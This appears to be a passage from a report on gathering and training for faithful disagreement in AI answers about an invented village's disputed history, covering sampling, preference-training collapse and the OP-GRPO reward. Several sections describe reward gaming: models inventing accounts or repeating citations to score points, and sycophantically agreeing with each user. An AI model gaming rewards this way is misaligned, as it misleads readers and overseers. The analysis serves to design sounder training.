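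A reference set needs every account, which is harder than finding any one of them. If three different accounts are each held by 10 per cent of residents, 29 respondents have only an 86 per cent chance of including all three. An evaluator may also want to hear an account from two people before listing it, in case the first misspoke. For an account held by 10 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of hearing it twice requires 46 respondents.

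Such samples are much too small to show how common a view is. If 3 of 29 respondents mention the secret sale, the share in the whole community could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. Wu and Bodhwani suggest attaching such intervals to any distribution of views used as a benchmark. For most small communities, researchers could use the interviews to check whether an answer leaves out an account, but not whether the mix of views across many answers matches the proportions among residents.

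### Why real samples are harder

The formula assumes that respondents are independent, but in a village many of them are related. If an interviewer speaks to 29 people from ten households, and everyone in a household tells the story the same way, the effective sample is ten. The chance of hearing an account told in 10 per cent of households then falls from 95 to 65 per cent. It is better to speak to one person in each of 29 households. Relatives who repeat a grandmother's story also count as one independent source for what happened, however many of them now believe it.

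The list from which people are sampled may also be incomplete. If soldiers forced families out, some may have settled in distant cities, and those who stayed near the new site may be the ones who minded least. Even a perfect random sample of the present village would miss the families who moved away. All the surveys described here recruited online, which would miss anyone without an internet connection.

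If 10 per cent of residents remember soldiers but fear keeps half of them from telling a stranger, the interviewer needs 59 respondents instead of 29. If none of them will say so, no sample is large enough. People may have good reason to be afraid when the ministry that moved them still controls their land or pensions. Removing names offers little protection in a place of 130 people, where a detail about a house or a job can identify the speaker.

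Some residents may know an account but have no right to pass it on, because it belongs to a particular family or only certain elders may tell it. Others may agree to talk to a historian but object to a technology company using their words. An interviewer therefore has to explain what will happen to each story and accept refusals. Those who refuse may share a view, so the remaining accounts can be unrepresentative even if the original sample was random.

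Choosing respondents deliberately can help with some of these problems. An interviewer might seek out each large family, both sides of a known quarrel, people who moved away, and the oldest residents, and ask each of them who would disagree. This often finds rare accounts faster than drawing names at random, but it can't measure how common they are. The interviews still take time, because people are more likely to tell a painful or unpopular story to someone they have come to trust.

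Replacing reluctant residents with simulated ones would avoid the delay but not the underlying problem. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers who conduct interviews to recreate one of their past interviews with a language model. The researchers were at first surprised by how closely the model's stories resembled those of their participants, but as the conversations went on, they noticed that the answers lacked depth and context. They also worried that simulation takes away people's ability to consent and erases communities' perspectives. A model will answer in a resident's name even if she would have refused the question or withdrawn her story. If a family declines to tell its version, the evaluator can record in the reference set that an account exists and that the family chose not to share it.

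## What training for faithful disagreement would require

A developer can use a list of accounts gathered from documents and residents to train a model as well as test it. Training experiments so far have dealt with familiar moral and political questions, or with conflicts between invented sources. None used the record of a thinly documented community, so applying their results to one is an inference.

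### How preference training narrows answers

After a model learns from web text, developers continue its training in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to write answers that raters prefer. Many developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

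Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that preference training can turn a majority among raters into near unanimity among answers. Suppose a share p of raters prefer one answer to the only alternative. In theory, the trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

π₀ × p^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the answer's probability before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' share to a power between 10 and 100.

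If two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.1 and 80 per cent of raters prefer one of them, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent of raters preferred "the villagers moved by choice" to "soldiers forced them out", the model would still give the first answer 98.3 per cent of the time.

Those raters would probably never have heard of the village. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that the untuned model already gave a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This would favour the official version, because the news reports have repeated it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that preference training does the most harm to groups with little representation in the raters' data.

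Slocum and colleagues propose a method that lets developers control the variety of answers separately from how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. At one setting, a view held by 80 per cent of raters would appear in about 80 per cent of answers. In practice, a setting between this one and ordinary training worked best, possibly because some disagreement between raters is noise. Matching the raters' proportions would still do little for the village, because each reader would get only one account and the proportions would reflect outsiders' guesses.

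### Whether tuning loses accounts or combines them

These calculations assume that raters choose between one-sided answers. If they can also choose an answer that reports both accounts, and most prefer it, the same process will make that answer dominate.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found signs that tuning Llama 2, a model from 2023, had gathered the useful content of several answers into one. They asked the untuned and tuned versions 434 contested questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and collected five answers per question from each. The untuned model mostly took one side. The tuned model mostly presented both sides, in answers about eleven times as long, and its five answers were much alike. On another 50 open-ended questions, material that appeared only in the untuned model's answers tended to be unhelpful.

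Their test could easily have missed a rare account. If the untuned model gives an account once in a hundred answers, a sample of five has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. GPT-4 also decided which missing material was helpful, and it might have given an unfamiliar account a low rating.

Later work found that tuning removes both mistakes and useful variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the untuned model's.

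| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating answers written by only two other models. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and it kept more diversity until preference training removed much of it. Preference training was still not the main cause of the loss in either version. Versions that skipped both imitation and preference training kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average but were much less accurate on school mathematics.

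For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent of the diversity loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On one programming test, less than 10 per cent remained, so tuning had mainly removed errors. They could not separate narrowing from error removal for questions about values, where Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity on one set. Their measures also could not show which perspectives had disappeared.

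### Losing the ability to give the other side

Asking a chatbot whether accounts differ helps only if the model can still produce the less common one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training could weaken this ability. They trained three models to favour one side of everyday decisions, such as individual choice over the needs of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and at identifying which of two answers expressed it. This decline came later when the models wrote in their own words.

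In Llama 3.1, both abilities fell almost to zero. Further training only in recognising which answer matched which view restored both to over 90 per cent on new questions, and the model largely kept its usual preference. Part of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the instructions for the two tasks. Commercial models probably lose less, because they learn from a mixture of aims, while the original training here was deliberately one-sided.

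Dierking and colleagues also propose giving training a target for how often each perspective should appear. In their theory, a perspective's final share is proportional to

r^(1−a) × q^a

Here r is its share after ordinary preference training, q is the developer's target, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target counts. In the example with 60 per cent of raters, "by choice" made up 98.3 per cent of the answers after ordinary training. With equal targets for the two accounts and a at 0.5, its share would fall to 88 per cent. To prevent viewpoint loss, a developer could treat "reports both accounts" as a third kind of answer and set a high target for it. Dierking and colleagues did not test this, but in preliminary experiments a practical version of their method moved a model's answers closer to a chosen mix of values.

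### How OP-GRPO rewards several viewpoints

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models to present several viewpoints without being asked. This would help readers who do not know that a dispute exists. Their method, OP-GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

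The data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations such as playing video games when there is no work to do. A language model wrote viewpoints on each situation, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues prepared 31,028 of these situations and found that 16,123 contained viewpoints that repeated one another. The researchers used a sentence encoder to find similar pairs and had a language model compare each pair three times. They deleted one viewpoint from a pair if the model judged at least twice that both meant the same.

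They then dropped situations with only one or two viewpoints. Where three or four remained, a model wrote enough new ones to make five, and people reviewed and lightly edited them. This is reasonable for moral dilemmas, where there is usually another consideration to add. For the village, it would mean inventing two explanations on top of the three in the documents.

The model that added these viewpoints also wrote 16,000 example answers, each a list of viewpoints followed by a prose summary. The models in the experiment learned this format by imitating these examples, then began reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations.

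To score an answer, a program matches the answer's viewpoints to those in the reference set. It masks words that are common in the question, because they can make unrelated sentences look alike, and then measures the similarity of every pair. It accepts a pair only if each viewpoint is the other's best match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It then removes both from the lists and continues. An answer containing both "soldiers emptied the houses" and "troops drove the families out" would therefore get credit for the use of force only once. In a test with paraphrased viewpoints, the program matched all of them correctly in 94 per cent of cases.

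The reward has three parts.

| Part | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of reference viewpoints that the answer matches | 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.3 |
| Uniqueness | The share of the answer's viewpoints that differ from one another | 0 to 0.3, in steps of 0.1 |
| Format | The right layout, with the listed viewpoints named again in the summary and no repeated lines | 0 to 0.2 |

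For each prompt, the program takes the reward for each answer in the group, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Average coverage for Qwen2.5-3B was 16.6 per cent with a plain prompt, 27.2 per cent with a prompt that explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 per cent after training. A separate model measured coverage by estimating how far each answer implied the reference viewpoints. The explicit prompt is the fairer baseline because the plain one also told the model to write a single paragraph.

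OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 reached 39.2 per cent with the explicit prompt, but this does not mean the small model had information about more viewpoints. Its training data came from the same collection as the test situations, so it had been trained to produce the kinds of viewpoint on the list, such as rights and duties. The prompt given to GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical and economic perspectives, among others.

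Fu and colleagues also used the questions from OvertonBench, the test in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues had asked people whether answers represented them. A model predicted those people's ratings. Its original judging prompt asked whether the whole answer represented a person's view, but Fu and colleagues changed it to ask whether the answer contained at least one clear viewpoint that matched. The trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.359, compared with 0.326 for the untrained model with the explicit prompt.

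The new wording fits the question of viewpoint loss better, because a former resident can find her account in an answer that also gives the ministry's. But these scores can't be compared with the original benchmark's, and the change favours the kind of answer that OP-GRPO produces. Ratings from people would be more convincing.

### Why an invented account costs nothing

OP-GRPO's reward does not include validity. The table shows the reward that four answers about the village would receive, assuming the matching is correct and each answer gets full marks for format.

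| Accounts in the answer | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Choice and force | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Choice, force and flood | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Choice, force, flood and an invented epidemic | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The last two answers earn the same reward. The epidemic account matches nothing in the reference set, but it differs from the other accounts, so it incurs no penalty. Guessing can even increase the reward. Suppose a model has learned only the accounts of choice and force, and adds a guess with a one in ten chance of matching the third account. A correct guess earns 0.3 points and a wrong one has no penalty, so the expected reward rises by 0.03.

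Another problem is that the coverage reward rises in steps and gives full marks once an answer covers 80 per cent of the reference set. If a village had five accounts, an answer could omit one without losing marks, probably the one the model had learned least well.

A reward for validity would break the tie. If validity were worth up to 0.5 points, the answer with the epidemic would lose 0.125. Guessing at the third account would then raise the expected score only if the guess had more than a 36 per cent chance of being right. If validity were worth up to 2 points, that threshold would rise to 69 per cent. Nobody has tested these weights on disputed histories, but a developer could use them to set how likely an account must be to be right before a model is rewarded for adding it.

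An invented viewpoint about video games does little harm, because readers can judge the argument for themselves. But a reader who knows nothing about a village has few ways to check a claim about its past, such as an invented epidemic. If somebody publishes the AI's answer, it may also become one of the few pages about the village that the next search finds.

The reference set may omit a real account, such as the secret land sale. When an account has no match, the program should therefore also check whether any document or recorded interview supports it, and send doubtful cases to a person.

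### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition could overturn a model's ranking of sources, also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to resist this effect. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and gave it two contradictory tables. They gave a second copy the same tables with one repeated, and trained it to produce the same answer probabilities as the unchanged copy. They also trained the second copy to match the first when neither table was repeated, to preserve its other behavior.

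The training used 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented subjects, with newspapers and private people as sources. The test used 361 other subjects, with government bodies and social media users as sources. Before training, repeating a table with no named source moved the model 45.9 points away from a government table. Training and a prompt about credibility together cut this shift by 79.2 per cent, to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government table. When a social media user's table competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 per cent.

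For the village, similar training should remove most of the extra weight the ministry's version gets from being copied. It would not correct a preference for the ministry itself, because the model learned to imitate its own earlier ranking. In the experiment with social media users, the preference for the government rose slightly. The test was multiple choice, so it shows which version a model picks but not whether it would report both.

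When the same table appears repeatedly in the training data, the copies add no new evidence, but two residents who independently tell the same story do. A model that answers questions about thinly documented places would need training examples of both, so that it learns to discount copies without discounting independent witnesses who agree.

### Combining several models

A developer can also combine models that represent different groups. In *Modular Pluralism*, a system from 2024, six models trained on different communities' texts each comment on a question, and another model merges the comments. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the system covered 39.2 per cent of the reference viewpoints, less than the small OP-GRPO model, although OP-GRPO again had the advantage of training on similar data.

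Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, instead used models without further training to estimate the distribution of opinion in a country. The system divides the population into groups by age and gender, and by whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a model selects as relevant to the survey question. A model then writes several perspectives for each group, and the system predicts how a person with each perspective would answer. It averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

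Across 28,763 combinations of country and question, including a separate test on health and the environment, the results were 8.4 to 26.4 per cent closer than Modular Pluralism's to real survey answers. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by size, partly because predictions for larger groups had larger errors.

These systems make it easier to see which groups an answer draws on, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that no method of combining outputs can recover a perspective that none of the parts contains. Grouping people by age and religion would not separate the villagers from the officials who moved them. A separate model of the village would also need far more text than a thesis and a few reports. It would probably be more practical to keep the village's documents in a searchable collection and train one model to report them faithfully.

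### Requirements for thin records

Researchers have tested some of the necessary parts separately, but mostly on subjects with plenty of sources.

| Requirement | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|
| Keep documents that contain a rare account | Proposed |
| Label accounts, holders, independent sources and type of conflict | Partly tested, in training for search agents |
| Reward coverage | Tested on moral and political questions |
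| Reward validity | Proposed for accounts of a disputed event |
| Reward attribution | Partly tested, on citations and evidence in documents |
| Reward true statements about gaps | Proposed |
| Discount copied reports | Tested on multiple-choice questions |
| Include questions with one right answer | Proposed as part of this training |
| Test on unseen communities | Proposed |

A filter should judge each document partly by what would be lost without it. If five news reports repeat a ministry's statement and only one chronicle mentions a flood, the developer can safely discard four of the reports but should keep the chronicle, even if it is badly written. Models recall rare accounts better when more documents contain them, but this association doesn't prove that keeping those documents improves recall. To test that directly, a developer could train two small models on text that is identical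 except that one model's text includes those documents, then ask both about the same places.

The labels specify what a faithful answer contains. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) comes closest to what is needed. It trains programs to score search agents' answers, using labels for whether sources are independent, how conflicts are attributed and how evidence is weighed. Many earlier search agents were trained mainly on whether their final answer was correct, a measure that gives no credit for reporting a dispute. Labelling answers about the village would also require people who know which witnesses are related and which reports copy one another.

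Annotators who label preference data should not have to choose a winner between two one-sided answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes methods that let annotators mark such pairs as ties. Annotators could then mark the answers "by choice" and "by force" as tied, and rank both below an answer that reports the disagreement.

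To reward attribution, the program needs to check that each source supports the claim attached to it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model on 350 passages from scholarly papers, rewarding it for finding the paper that the original author had cited. That works because the published citation is the answer key. *Look as You Think* (2025) rewards a model for linking each step of its reasoning to part of a page, but warns that a model can exploit such a reward by pointing to the same part repeatedly. A model answering questions about the village could similarly cite the thesis after every sentence, so the program should check each claim together with its source and who holds it.

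If the program rewarded any warning that other accounts may exist, the model could add one to every answer. The program should therefore give credit only for gaps recorded in the labels, such as the absence of interviews with the oldest residents, and deduct points for invented ones.

The examples also need to include questions with a single answer. Every situation in the OP-GRPO data had at least five viewpoints, so the model was never trained to give just one. If all the sources agree on when the village moved, the answer should give only that date. Other examples should contain a claim that reliable evidence has disproved, so that the model learns to reject it.

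Some training questions should begin by stating a belief the user holds, for example that the villagers moved by choice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can look pluralistic across all its users while agreeing with each one. The correct answer should therefore contain the same accounts whatever the user believes.

Finally, developers should keep some communities entirely out of the training data and use them only for testing. Holding back a few questions about each village is not enough, because the model could learn the village's accounts from the other questions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on groups absent from training. They also recommend including questions on which groups agree, to detect differences that a model has made up. New interviews would make the best test, since published documents may already be in a model's training data.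 The number of communities matters more than the number of questions, because fifty questions about one village test only one record.

### A training example

The following example uses the invented village, with a few added details. The model receives all ten documents and the question "Why did the people of the village move to the new site?" These are the labels for the accounts.

| Account | Who holds it | Documents | Independent sources |
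|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers chose to go | The ministry and a district officer | 6 | 2 |
| Soldiers forced them out | Former residents, in three separate sets of interviews | 3 | 3 |
| A flood drove them away | The author of a parish chronicle | 1 | 1 |

Further labels record that these explanations exclude one another and that the evidence does not settle the dispute. They also record that all the sources date the move to March 1974, that outsiders wrote every document, and that none contains the oldest residents' memories.

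A good answer would be:

> The sources give different reasons for the village's move in March 1974. The ministry and a district officer reported that people chose to go, and the news coverage repeats the ministry's statement. Former residents told three separate interviewers that soldiers forced them out. A parish chronicle attributes the move to a flood. Outsiders wrote all of these documents, and none records what the oldest residents remembered.

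A bad answer would be:

> Some people say the villagers chose to leave for better houses. Others say they left because of soldiers, a flood or an epidemic. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

The bad answer contains all three documented accounts, so OP-GRPO would give it the same points for coverage and uniqueness as the good one. But it invents an epidemic, does not identify who holds each account, and does not mention the gap in the record. It also suggests a compromise that no source supports.

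Annotators should mark these faults separately. If they recorded only that the first answer was better, the model might learn to prefer longer answers, because the good answer has 64 words and the bad one has 34. The training data should therefore include long bad answers and a related question, "When did the village move?", for which the best answer is "In March 1974."

### Length, false balance and privacy

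Many readers want an answer about as short as "The villagers moved by choice." When space is short, a model could write, "The sources disagree about whether the villagers chose to leave," which omits the details but warns the reader. Covering more viewpoints does not always require a very long answer. Summaries from the trained Qwen2.5-3B averaged 327 tokens, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism, although the trained model also writes a list of viewpoints before each summary.

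Rewarding a model for covering different accounts can create false balance because a poorly supported account, such as one describing a flood, earns as much credit as better-supported ones. Stating how many independent sources support each account helps readers judge them, but it does not establish which one is true. If river records showed no flood in the year described, the accounts' labels should change and the model should stop presenting the flood as a possibility. Developers would therefore have to pay people to revise the labels as evidence appears. They would also need to check where new accounts come from, since anyone who knew about the reward could publish invented testimony.

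Attribution can put people at risk in a small village, where a single detail may identify the speaker. The program should give full credit to an answer that attributes a view to "former residents" when a more precise description would be dangerous. Keeping interviews separate from the training data would make it easier to remove one if a resident withdrew consent, because a model may retain what it learned from a document after the developer deletes it.

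Even a general description can identify the source when only one family tells a particular story. The model should then leave the story out unless the family agrees to its use. The family should also decide whether an answer may mention that an undisclosed account exists, because neighbours in a small village might guess whose it is.
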